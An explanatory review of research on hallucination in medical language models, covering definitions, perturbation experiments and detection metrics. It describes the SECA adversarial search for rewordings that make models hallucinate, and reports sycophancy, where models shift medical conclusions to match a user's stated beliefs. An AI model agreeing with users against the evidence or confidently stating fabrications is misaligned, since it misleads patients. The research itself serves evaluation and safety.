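# Hallucination in medical language models when questions or reasoning are altered, and how it is detected

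## What counts as a hallucination, an error and a perturbation

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Models trained on enough medical writing answer many medical exam questions correctly, and some already assist in triage and clinical decisions. They also make false statements about medicine, in the same fluent prose. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, a term borrowed loosely from psychiatry, where it means perceiving something that is not there.

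Much of what researchers know about hallucination in medical language models comes from altering questions or the models' reasoning. They replace a word with a synonym, add an invented test result to a case, or delete a step from the model's written reasoning, then check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't or fails to change when it should. Other researchers build detectors that try to identify hallucinated answers after the model has given them. The results of both kinds of work depend on how each research group defines hallucination, and not all groups use the same definition.

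### Definitions of medical hallucination

A medical hallucination is content stated as fact that is false, or that neither the input nor accepted medical evidence supports. The input is the question and anything supplied with it, such as a patient's record. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for checking discharge summaries, separates factual hallucinations, which contradict established knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which are inconsistent with the source document. For example, a summary that lists a penicillin allergy found nowhere in the patient's record contains a faithfulness hallucination. A reader could detect it only by checking the record, because the allergy is common and listing it contradicts no medical knowledge.

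Published definitions differ on which false statements count as hallucinations. *MHB*, a benchmark of complex clinical tasks by Lu, Liu and colleagues, requires the statement to be plausible. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test of medical models, requires the model to be confident as well. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) restricts the term to faults that could alter clinical decisions.

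*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, discusses plausibility most fully. It defines a hallucination as a plausible error, which may be impactful or benign, so an error that the user would spot at once doesn't count. This definition makes sense for describing risk, because subtle mistakes are more likely than obvious ones to go unnoticed and affect the patient's care. It is harder to apply when labelling answers, because the same false drug interaction might fool a patient but not a pharmacist, and whether it counted as a hallucination would then depend on the reader. Granstedt and colleagues don't specify how plausible an error must be to qualify.

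Harm is easier to handle as a separate label, so that reviewers still record a trivial falsehood as incorrect. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), reviewers of chatbot answers mark whether an excerpt contains incorrect information that would hinder the patient, incorrect information too minor to matter, or no incorrect information.

Some definitions are much wider. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) counts misunderstanding the task and omitting clinically important information as hallucinations. An omission can be dangerous, but it falls outside the definition above because it states nothing. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives a formal definition that is wider still. Let *f*(*s*) be the only correct output for an input *s*, and *h*(*s*) the model's output. The model hallucinates if, no matter how long it is trained, there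 is still some *s* for which *h*(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*). This condition suits the computability proofs that theorists devised it for, but it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists, so it is unsuitable for anyone who wants models to admit ignorance.

### Errors, abstentions and justified inferences

The clearest rule for separating hallucinations from other errors comes from outside medicine. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) put 827 general-knowledge questions in Arabic to 17 models and labelled the replies by hand. They count a false claim as a hallucination if the model presents it as fact. A wrong answer given with hesitation, or a plain "I don't know", counts only as an error. Hallucinations are therefore a subset of errors.

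Whether a wrong answer counts as a hallucination or an error depends on how confidently the model states it, as a case in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* illustrates. A woman 28 weeks pregnant may have Lyme disease, for which amoxicillin is a safe and effective treatment. "Tetracycline is the best next step" would be a hallucination, while "Perhaps tetracycline, but I am not certain" would be an error, even though a patient who acts on the hedged answer is no better off.

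HalluScore's detailed instructions to annotators are less tidy than its criterion. A reply that misreads the question counts as a faithfulness hallucination, while an invented fact given in reply to an unanswerable question counts as a factual one. A cautious reply is not a hallucination, but one containing "many people believe" is, presumably because it repeats a claim without casting doubt on it, so annotators have to judge which kind of caution a reply contains. If the main answer is right but a detail is false, annotators label the reply "no hallucination" and mark the false words separately. Medicine could not adopt this last rule as it stands, because a reply that named the right drug but gave ten times the correct dose would be labelled "no hallucination".

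Alansari and Luqman also told the models to answer briefly and without additional details, and the replies of GPT-o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, averaged 5.2 words. Such short replies leave little room to express doubt, so some of the confident falsehoods they counted might have been qualified in a longer reply.

Researchers who plant false details in medical questions use nearly the same definition of hallucination. *Multi model assurance analysis* used 300 simulated patient cases, each with one fabricated sign, test or condition, and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the fabrication. It did not count answers that expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or ignored it, as Medical Economics (2025) reported. Under any such rule, a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate means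 little without the share of questions the model actually answered.

Justified inference is harder to classify because it also adds something that nobody said. A doctor who hears about burning stomach pain and antacids may write "likely peptic ulcer disease" although the patient never used those words. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) sorts the claims in clinical notes into five tiers. Direct statements, paraphrases (including a generic drug name for a brand name) and reasonable inferences count as supported, while claims with no basis in the conversation and claims that contradict it count as hallucinated. The most important distinction is between inference and what the paper calls speculated overreach. Its example of overreach is a note that records a family history of diabetes for a patient who reported no family history. That looks more like a contradiction, and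 a borderline case would have been more helpful.

Some cases are borderline. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* counts a summary that changed "edema" to "leg swelling" as hallucinated, because edema can affect any part of the body. Under Augnito's tiers, the same words might well be an acceptable paraphrase. Such choices have large effects. When Augnito gave its automatic judge clinical criteria and reference material instead of strictly literal instructions, the measured hallucination rate fell from 35% to 9%.

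### The wrong letter in a multiple-choice exam

HalluScore's criterion applies to replies written in words, but many medical tests ask for a letter. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) instructed models to return only the letter, with no explanation. If the correct option is B and the model returns "C", the reply expresses neither confidence nor doubt. A hallucination rate based on such replies adds no information to the exam score. If a bare letter counts as an assertion, every wrong answer is a hallucination, and the rate is 100% minus the accuracy. If it counts as a forced choice, no answer can be a hallucination, and the rate is always zero.

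Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models hallucinate partly because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On a four-option question with no penalty for wrong answers, a blind guess scores a quarter of a mark on average and a blank scores nothing. Deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer would remove this advantage, since ¼ − ¾ × ⅓ = 0. A wrong answer such as C may therefore be a guess, but it may equally be a mistake that the model would repeat every time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that wrong answers need not come from random guessing.

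Some tests try to address this by changing the answer options. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, includes questions on which "None of the above" is correct, so that a model can reject a set of false choices. The score is still one for the right option and zero for anything else. Free-text answers do not guarantee that hallucinations are separated from other errors either. In *Med-HEAL* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o judged answers that BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, had written about discharge summaries. GPT-4o found 348 of them incorrect and then sorted those by type of hallucination, labelling 98.0% as factual errors and 5.2% as containing fabricated sources. The sorting did not take into account whether BioMistral-7B had hedged.

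The cautious course is to call a wrong letter an error, and to keep "hallucination" for false statements in the text that accompanies it.

That text is often a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. When asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the model reasoned that it was acetazolamide, option A. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic", but the new chain still described the condition as acute mountain sickness, and the answer was again A. This misreading of the question can't be detected from the answer alone, and it is a faithfulness hallucination under HalluScore's instructions.

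"Faithfulness" has two meanings in this field that are easy to confuse. A faithfulness hallucination is a mismatch between the output and its source. Faithfulness of reasoning is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Written reasoning can quote the patient's record accurately and still have had no influence on the multiple-choice answer.

The mountain sickness question comes from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. MedQA's multiple-choice questions come from medical licensing examinations, including the American one. PubMedQA contains questions about the abstracts of biomedical papers, with "yes", "no" or "maybe" as the answer.

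### Sorting the perturbations

A perturbation is a deliberate, controlled change that researchers make to a question, its answer options, its context or the model's reasoning to see how it affects the output. To interpret the result, readers need to know what the researchers edited and whether the correct answer should change. An edit is meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same, even if the edit adds new material, and answer-changing if a different answer becomes correct.

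| Part edited | Example that keeps the correct answer | Example that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A synonym or a paraphrased sentence | None: a rewording that changes the answer has changed a fact |
| Facts | A new age that has no bearing on the treatment | A pregnancy, where the best drug is unsafe in pregnancy |
| Options | Additional wrong options | Removal of the correct option, so that "None of the above" is right |
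| Context | An irrelevant sentence before the question | A different abstract, with the opposite finding |
| Chain | Any edit, since the question stays as it was | None |

An edit meant to leave the correct answer unchanged can accidentally make another answer correct. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* used a language model to write additional wrong options and instructed it not to write broader or narrower versions of the correct one. If the correct answer is "pneumonia", for example, a new option reading "bacterial pneumonia" may also be correct, in which case switching to it would not be an error.

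Edits to clinical facts are the most troublesome, because many of them matter medically without changing the correct answer. Xu and colleagues built 30 edits, 17 to the reasoning chain and 13 to the question. They tagged an edit as preserving if it leaves the clinical content intact, and as destructive if it changes evidence that should affect a sound chain. Reversing a severity word, negating a finding, and swapping the patient's age or sex are all destructive. But a destructive edit need not change the correct answer. When two board-certified clinicians re-examined 197 perturbed questions, they found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. If a model gives the same answer after a destructive edit, that answer alone doesn't show whether the model weighed the new fact and rightly dismissed it or ignored it.

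The tags also describe the type of edit rather than its effect on each question. One of the destructive edits deletes a sentence other than the last, but in a long case history that sentence may be irrelevant to the answer. Xu and colleagues did exclude questions that an edit would have left unchanged, such as those with no severity word to reverse. Including them would have made the models look more stable than they were.

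A changed answer counts against the model after a synonym swap, but after an edit that corrupts a decisive step in the chain of reasoning, a changed answer is evidence that the model relied at least partly on that chain. The correct answer stays the same because the question has not changed, but the corrupted step should affect the model's answer if that answer depends on its reasoning.

### Why accuracy hides instability

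An answer flip is a change in the final answer after a perturbation. Comparing accuracy before and after the perturbation is a poor substitute for counting flips, because gains cancel losses. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly. Researchers then reword every question without changing its meaning, and 14 correct answers turn wrong while 10 wrong answers turn right. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, although the result changed on 24 questions, or 12% of the exam.

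A significance test on the accuracies would not show a problem either. If rewording were as likely to help as to hurt, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would occur more than half the time. The test measures whether the model got worse on average. It matters more to a patient whether the advice depends on how someone phrased the question, and here it did in at least 24 cases.

The model may have changed its answer on more than 24 questions. It got 30 questions wrong both times, and on some of them it may have switched from one wrong option to another. If it did so on six, the flip rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%, but those six changes don't affect the accuracy figures.

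Flips also need a baseline, because many systems choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same unedited question. Xu and colleagues avoided most of this variation by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word fragment. Researchers who sample at random instead have to repeat the unaltered question to measure how often the answer changes without an edit.

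### Measures of detection

A detector is any procedure that scores an answer by how likely it is to be hallucinated. Suppose 40 of 200 answers are hallucinated, and a detector flags 50 answers, 30 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Its recall, the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

Precision depends on how common hallucinations are. The same detector wrongly flagged 20 of the 160 sound answers, or 12.5%. If it had the same error rates on 1,000 answers of which only 20 were hallucinated, it would catch 15 of them and raise about 122 false alarms, so its precision would drop to about 11%. Low precision is a practical problem even in systems that work fairly well overall. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a pipeline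 that checks each claim against passages from European cardiology guidelines. Only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims it rejected were true hallucinations.

Unlike precision and recall, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not require a cut-off score above which the detector flags an answer. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC compares one answer of each kind, it does not depend on how common hallucinations are. When they are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms for each hallucination it catches.

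Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated or measured confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to answers, about 80% of them are correct. A model can rank its answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. A model that attached 95% confidence to every sound answer and 90% to every hallucinated one would have an AUROC of 1, but every answer given 90% confidence would be wrong. The model with 160 correct answers out of 200 could attach 80% confidence to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5.

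## Rewording a medical question, and changing its correct answer

It is difficult for a model both to keep its answer when a medical question is only reworded and to change it when a different answer becomes correct. Either is easy alone. A model that answered "A" to every question would never change its answer after a rewording, but it would also miss every case in which "A" had stopped being correct. One that switched options after any edit would always abandon outdated answers, along with answers that were still correct.

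### Synonyms and rearranged sentences

The simplest rewordings replace medical terms with synonyms or rearrange the sentences. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tried both on 100 questions from MedMCQA. Lexical changes swapped a term for an equivalent, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", while syntactic changes restructured the sentence or substituted related phrases. The paper tested two general-purpose models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and three medical ones, BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT. All five date from 2024 or earlier, and the two BERT models belong to a family designed to classify text rather than write it.

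Alkaeed mainly measured how similar each reply was to a reference answer. One of the measures, BERTScore, compares the meanings of words in two texts on a scale up to 100. The models' scores fell by 2.3 to 3.8 points after lexical changes and by 4.3 to 5.4 points after syntactic ones. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% on the original questions to 93–95% after syntactic changes. These drops are modest and don't support the abstract's claim that models "often break down" when sentences are rearranged.

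The paper's conclusion describes the fall in valid responses as a fall in accuracy, but 98–99% can't be an exam score. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models in September 2026, and the best of them, which is years newer than GPT-3.5, answered 83.8% of the study's MedMCQA questions correctly.

Similarity scores are also a poor way to find dangerous changes. "Start insulin today" and "do not start insulin today" share most of their words, and Alkaeed acknowledges that such scores can miss negation and disease stage. A worked example in the paper is more informative. The model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. After a lexical change, it kept that diagnosis but no longer followed the formatting instructions. After a syntactic change, it answered "pulmonary edema".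 Such a switch to a wrong diagnosis could harm a patient, but Alkaeed doesn't report how many of the 100 questions produced one.

Some of the edits may have changed the meaning. Alkaeed gives "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation", but auscultation is the act of listening to the body and a stethoscope is the instrument. If a model misinterprets a sentence altered in this way, the error is partly due to the edit.

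Earlier experiments that Alkaeed reviews also found small effects in stronger models. GPT-4 kept its score on biomedical questions when researchers misspelled words, and lost about 2–3% of its accuracy on a paraphrasing task when they reordered the answer choices.

### Positive and negative questions about a treatment

Unlike exam questions, patients' questions often reveal what the patient already believes. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects models' answers. They wrote pairs of questions such as "Does [treatment] work for [condition]?" and "Does [treatment] not work for [condition]?" Other pairs asked about safety or cost, or mentioned what a friend, a doctor or an AI system had said about the treatment.

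Yun and colleagues built 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments and conditions taken from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of clinical trials. They supplied the abstracts of the relevant trials with every question, so both questions in a pair came with the same evidence. The eight models they tested included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both from late 2025), versions of Llama and Qwen, and two sizes of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model.

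Because "yes" to one question in a pair and "no" to the other can express the same conclusion, the researchers compared the meaning of the answers rather than their wording. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each answer according to whether it described the medical outcome as higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or as uncertain. The researchers then calculated how often the two labels matched. For a baseline, they asked the model being tested the positive question twice and compared those two answers in the same way.

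| Questions | Agreement, same question twice | Agreement, positive and negative question | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical questions and conversations | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 |
| Single technical questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 |
| Four-turn conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |
| Single questions in plain language | 75.5% | 71.9% | 3.6 |

Changing the framing reduced the odds of agreement by about a fifth overall, and with so many pairs the effect is very unlikely to be chance. However, about 24 of every 100 pairs disagreed when the model answered the same question twice, compared with 28 when the framing differed, so most of the disagreement would have occurred without any change of wording. Some of it may also come from the judge model, which could label two equivalent answers differently.

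Yun and colleagues repeated only the positive questions, which weakens their baseline. If models answer negative questions less consistently, perhaps because "Does X not work?" is awkward to parse, pairs containing one would agree less often even if the framing did not push the conclusion in either direction. Repeating the negative questions as well would separate this inconsistency from the effect of framing.

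The gap is larger in conversations partly because the user adds claims and social pressure to the change in framing. By the second turn, one version of the user has mentioned a friend's success and many positive testimonials, while the other has mentioned a friend's failure and negative testimonials. By the third, the user has decided for or against the treatment and asks the model to agree. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. The gap generally widened as the conversation went on, though apparently not for GPT-5.1 or the larger HuatuoGPT-o1.

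Plain language made no significant difference to the models' sensitivity to framing. Yun and colleagues had expected it to increase that sensitivity, and they suggest it may not have because the models received the same abstracts for the plain and technical questions. A system that searches for its own evidence could retrieve different documents for "womb cancer" and "uterine carcinosarcoma".

The study also shows that text similarity is a weak measure of stability, because it can miss disagreements between conclusions. Pairs of answers to positive and negative questions disagreed more often than pairs of answers to the same question, yet their text was almost as similar. The average similarity of the answers' numerical representations differed between the two kinds of pair by no more than 0.03 for any model.

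### Searching for a wording that causes hallucination

An average over ordinary rewordings can hide a few that do much more damage. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) searches for those few automatically. One language model proposes new wordings of a multiple-choice question. The search keeps the wordings that make the model under test more likely to choose a particular wrong option, another language model rejects any that change the question's meaning, and the process repeats with the rest. SECA is meant to add no information to the question, unlike the public-health study, which compares rewording with injected misinformation.

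Liang and colleagues used 347 questions from MMLU, a general test of knowledge, covering 16 subjects that include clinical knowledge and anatomy. They chose questions that all their main target models already answered correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if the model chose a wrong option and also gave an explanation that GPT-4.1 classified as false or as misrepresenting the question.

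On the clinical knowledge questions, GPT-4o mini hallucinated in 2% of single attempts with the original wording and 32% with the wording the search found. GPT-4.1 nano went from 0% to 21%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 7% to 28%. The paper's headline figures are higher because they count a question if at least one of 30 attempts produced a hallucination. By that measure, GPT-4o mini went from 5% to 46%. Thirty attempts give a rare failure many chances to appear, so a model that hallucinated independently in 5% of attempts would do so at least once on about 79% of questions.

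No rewording made GPT-4 hallucinate on clinical knowledge, but on anatomy, the other medical subject, its hallucination rate over 30 attempts rose from 1% to 49%. Liang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only the first 30% of their questions, an average of six or seven per subject, so neither result is precise.

Some of the successful rewordings probably changed the meaning of the question. Two people checked a sample and rejected about 23% and 32% of the rewordings that the checking model had accepted. The paper reports almost no errors of meaning for SECA, but it used the same checking model to measure them. In one published sequence, a question about the "wild progenitor" of maize ends up asking which "historical plant" was its ancestor, dropping the requirement that the plant be wild. If edits like this changed the correct answer, some of the apparent hallucinations would be reasonable replies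 to a different question.

SECA searches for wordings that cause hallucinations, so its success rates don't estimate how often a patient would encounter one. They do show that a model can answer the standard wording correctly and still get another wording wrong. The models tested were small or old even by 2025 standards, and Liang and colleagues left reasoning models to future work.

### Replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers"

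The opposite test changes which answer is correct and checks whether the model switches to it. For *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option in each, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered the original and altered versions of those 68.

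| Model | Correct on the original (of 68) | Correct after replacement (of 68) | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The paper's text lists the drops for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in an order that does not match the counts in its table.

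Accuracy fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Accuracy on the original questions poorly predicted the size of the drop. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered 63 of the original questions correctly, but after the replacement DeepSeek-R1 answered 6 fewer correctly and Gemini answered 23 fewer.

### Do the drops show pattern matching?

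Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that models match statistical patterns from their training data instead of reasoning through the case. They argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning. A model that works out that the patient needs only reassurance should choose "None of the other answers" when no remaining option offers it. If a model has only learned to associate such cases with "Reassurance", it may choose another familiar treatment once that option is gone.

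However, the two versions don't require quite the same reasoning. Many exam questions ask for the best next step, which a candidate can find by comparing the options. Suppose the options are reassurance, a blood test, a scan and surgery. The candidate only needs to know that reassurance is better than the other three. If reassurance is removed, the candidate has to decide whether a blood test is bad enough to reject outright, and even a doctor who ranks all four correctly might hesitate.

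Models may also avoid the new option because it is unusual. A model that has seen many exam questions whose answer is a named disease or drug may have learned not to choose anything else. This would also be pattern matching, but it would concern exam format and be weak evidence of how the model would treat an unfamiliar patient. A control could measure this effect by replacing a wrong option with "None of the other answers" and keeping the correct one. If accuracy still fell, the phrase itself would be distracting the models. Bedi and colleagues report no such control, and they didn't give the modified questions to doctors, so it is unclear how much a competent person's score would fall.

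The answer key is another possible source of error. The clinician's review excluded 32 of the 100 modified questions, so "None of the other answers" was often not clearly correct. If the clinician mistakenly kept a few questions where another option was also defensible, those could account for much of DeepSeek-R1's drop, which was only six questions.

Chance could plausibly explain DeepSeek-R1's drop, but not the other models' drops. The paper gives only the net drops, not how many answers changed in each direction. If six of DeepSeek-R1's answers turned wrong and none turned right, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If 11 turned wrong and five turned right, it would occur about 21% of the time. o3-mini had only three original answers wrong, so the split most consistent with chance is 14 turning wrong and three turning right, which would still occur only about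 1% of the time. The equivalent figures for the other four models are even lower. The paper's confidence intervals are less useful. Their limits are all multiples of 1/74, but the test had 68 questions, which suggests that the intervals came from a different version of the data.

The large drops are therefore real, and they show that a high exam score can depend on the correct answer being among the options. They don't establish why, because a model would lose marks on this test if it associates cases with answers, or if it reasons adequately about the patient but tends to avoid rejecting every option.

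### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have since superseded all six that Bedi and colleagues tested. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 95.84% of MedQA questions correctly, 4.80 percentage points more than GPT-4o. This doesn't show how accurate GPT-5 would be if the correct option were missing, because models with equal scores on the original questions fell by very different amounts.

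Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a related test in which they removed all the options and asked for an answer in words. Their 14 models included GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus, all from 2026, and several older ones. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. The two medically specialised models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, had the largest drops.

Guessing explains part of this. If a model knew the answers to 50.9% of four-option questions and guessed at random on the rest, it would score about 63% with the options in view. That leaves about 19 points unexplained. Models may recognise a correct answer that they can't produce unaided. Grading may also contribute. A question that begins "Which of the following" can have several good answers once its options are hidden, but the judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, accepted only those that matched the answer key.

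The same study tested whether the models had memorised the questions, which are public and could have been in their training data. The researchers showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question. The strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four. But accuracy held up on the questions that models could not reconstruct, which is evidence that high scores don't come mainly from remembering specific questions. This evidence is indirect, because a model might remember a question well enough to answer it without being able to reproduce it from four options.

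*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) concludes that the close match between models' scores for diagnosis and for clinical reasoning "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis". Ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, diagnosed hospital patients and justified their diagnoses, and each response received a separate score for the diagnosis and the reasoning. Across 3,033 responses, the two scores never differed by three or more points, and knowing one removed about 41% of the uncertainty about the other.

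Correlated scores for diagnosis and justification do not show that a model used its stated reasoning to reach the diagnosis. A model could reach the right diagnosis by association and then write a good justification, because textbooks contain a standard one for most diagnoses. The scores would also rise and fall together if some cases were easier than others. Separating these possibilities requires an intervention, such as the clinical edits Xu and colleagues used to audit the reasoning chain.

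### Cases in which the familiar answer is wrong

Researchers can also test for pattern matching by writing new questions whose obvious answer is wrong, without using an odd option such as "None of the other answers". In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such questions for a test called mARC-QA. They based it on the Einstellung effect, people's tendency to stick with a familiar method when a problem calls for a different one.

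In one question, a patient takes an anticoagulant, a drug that makes bleeding more likely, and the case description suggests a brain bleed. But the description also says the patient has no brain, so a bleed there is impossible. Other questions put a test result near the usual threshold for treatment and then give a reason the threshold doesn't apply. Of the 100 questions, 53 include an option to seek more information, which is sometimes correct because the case doesn't yet justify any treatment.

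Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, at 48%. Most of the others scored below 50%, and several scored near or below the 20% expected from guessing. Medalpaca and two Meditron models, all specialised in medicine, scored close to zero because they gave off-topic replies instead of answering the questions, so their scores can't be evidence of inflexible reasoning.

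The models were also overconfident. Kim and colleagues asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days to produce some variation, and treated agreement between the answers as a measure of confidence. The models often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones but still overconfident.

These questions test flexible reasoning more directly than Bedi and colleagues' substitution, because the correct option is an ordinary clinical action. But mARC-QA has no unmodified versions of its questions. For example, it has no matching question about an anticoagulated patient who does have a brain, so it is impossible to tell how much of a model's poor score comes from the twist rather than from other difficulties. Kim and colleagues tried to limit this problem by including only questions that at least two of three physicians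 considered reasonable for a medical graduate.

On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the five physicians answered incorrectly, so Kim and colleagues checked whether those questions were faulty. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% of them and consistently wrong on 40%. The researchers argue that faulty questions would have made its answers inconsistent. That would be true of ambiguous questions, but if the answer key were wrong, a sound model would consistently be marked wrong. DeepSeek-R1 and the physicians both missed eight questions, which are the most likely to have a wrong key. The researchers inspected these eight and found no systematic flaws.

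The results are also old. Kim and colleagues set a December 2024 cut-off for the models and leave open whether newer reasoning models can overcome the Einstellung effect.

### When a failure is a hallucination

Two mistakes on mARC-QA show that models can fail the same test in different ways. In one question, the patient's blood pressure reading comes from an amputated limb, and o1 proposed measuring the pressure on the forehead with a specialised cuff. No such cuff exists, so this is a hallucination by any of the usual definitions. In another, the patient appeared to be unconscious and the right first step was to try to wake them, but GPT-4o chose a different step. That mistake need not involve any false statement about medicine.

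GPT-4o's answer about the patient without a brain is harder to classify. The model reasoned that an abnormal recording of the brain's electrical activity could indicate a bleed inside the skull. That would be sensible for most patients, but here it conflicts with the question. It therefore resembles a faithfulness hallucination, though Kim and colleagues describe it as a failure of deduction. GPT-4o also presented the bleed only as a possibility, and under the rule that Alansari and Luqman applied to general-knowledge answers, a hedged falsehood is an error rather than a hallucination.

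If rewording a question changes a model's conclusion from the same trial abstracts, so that it says first that a treatment helps and then that it harms, at least one answer misrepresents the evidence. That answer is a hallucination if the model states it as fact. Yun and colleagues measured only whether the answers agreed, so their figures don't show which answer was wrong. Matching answers can also be wrong, since a model can misread the abstracts in the same way both times.

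Bedi and colleagues measured drops in exam accuracy, and a wrong answer is not necessarily a hallucination. Their six models gave a total of 153 wrong answers to the modified questions. Some of the accompanying reasoning may have included a claim that an unsuitable treatment was standard care, which would be a hallucination. Other wrong answers may have followed a correct statement that no option was ideal and a choice of the least bad one. Because the study scored only the final choices, its results don't show how many of the errors involved hallucination.

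## False and misleading material added to a question

Hallucinations are easier to count when researchers put a falsehood into the question, because they know in advance what the model should reject. For example, if they invent a blood test and the model explains what the patient's result means, that explanation is false even if the rest of the reply is good.

The added material can be an invented detail, a false claim about real medicine, or context that is true but misleading. The benchmark of clinical tasks by Lu and colleagues includes an invented drug, "Neurostatin". Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives an example of a false claim, a hospital discharge note that tells patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. True context can mislead if, for example, a child with sickle cell disease has parents from a region where another blood disorder is common. A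 model that gives this fact too much weight will choose the wrong diagnosis.

Each addition tests a different ability. To reject Neurostatin, a model has to detect that it has no information about the drug, although an unfamiliar name could also belong to a real drug approved after the model was trained. To reject the cold milk, it needs information about how doctors treat the bleeding. It has to weigh the child's family history against the blood results, because the history contains nothing to reject.

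### Invented details in patient cases

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 simulated, physician-validated cases, each containing one fabrication. They tested the models under three conditions: default settings, a cautionary prompt written to reduce hallucinations, and a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and at zero the model takes the most probable one.

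The models elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of cases on average without the cautionary prompt and 44% with it. GPT-4o, the best of the six, went from 53% to 23%, so the other five averaged about 69% without the prompt and 48% with it. The range of 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods" in the paper's abstract probably describes only the results without the cautionary prompt, because it excludes GPT-4o's 23% and Medical Economics gives 83% as the highest rate without safeguards.

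Each case came in a short and a long version with the same medical content, and the short versions produced slightly more hallucinations. The number of distinct fabrications is uncertain. Two versions of 300 cases, given to six models under three conditions, would produce 10,800 replies, but Omar and colleagues report 5,400. Either each model received only one version of each case under each condition, or the 300 cases include both versions and there were only 150 distinct fabrications.

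Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. The models' most probable wording also built on the invented detail, so random sampling was not the main cause of the hallucinations. Such a model may give the same false answer every time, and detectors that look for disagreement between repeated answers can miss it.

Every case contained a fabrication, so the experiment can't show how often the cautionary prompt makes a model doubt a real but rare test. This could matter a great deal in a hospital, where real tests far outnumber invented ones. If 100 of 10,000 questions mentioned an invented test, and the prompt made the model doubt the real test in 5% of the others, the model would give 495 false warnings and, at GPT-4o's rate, at most 77 correct ones.

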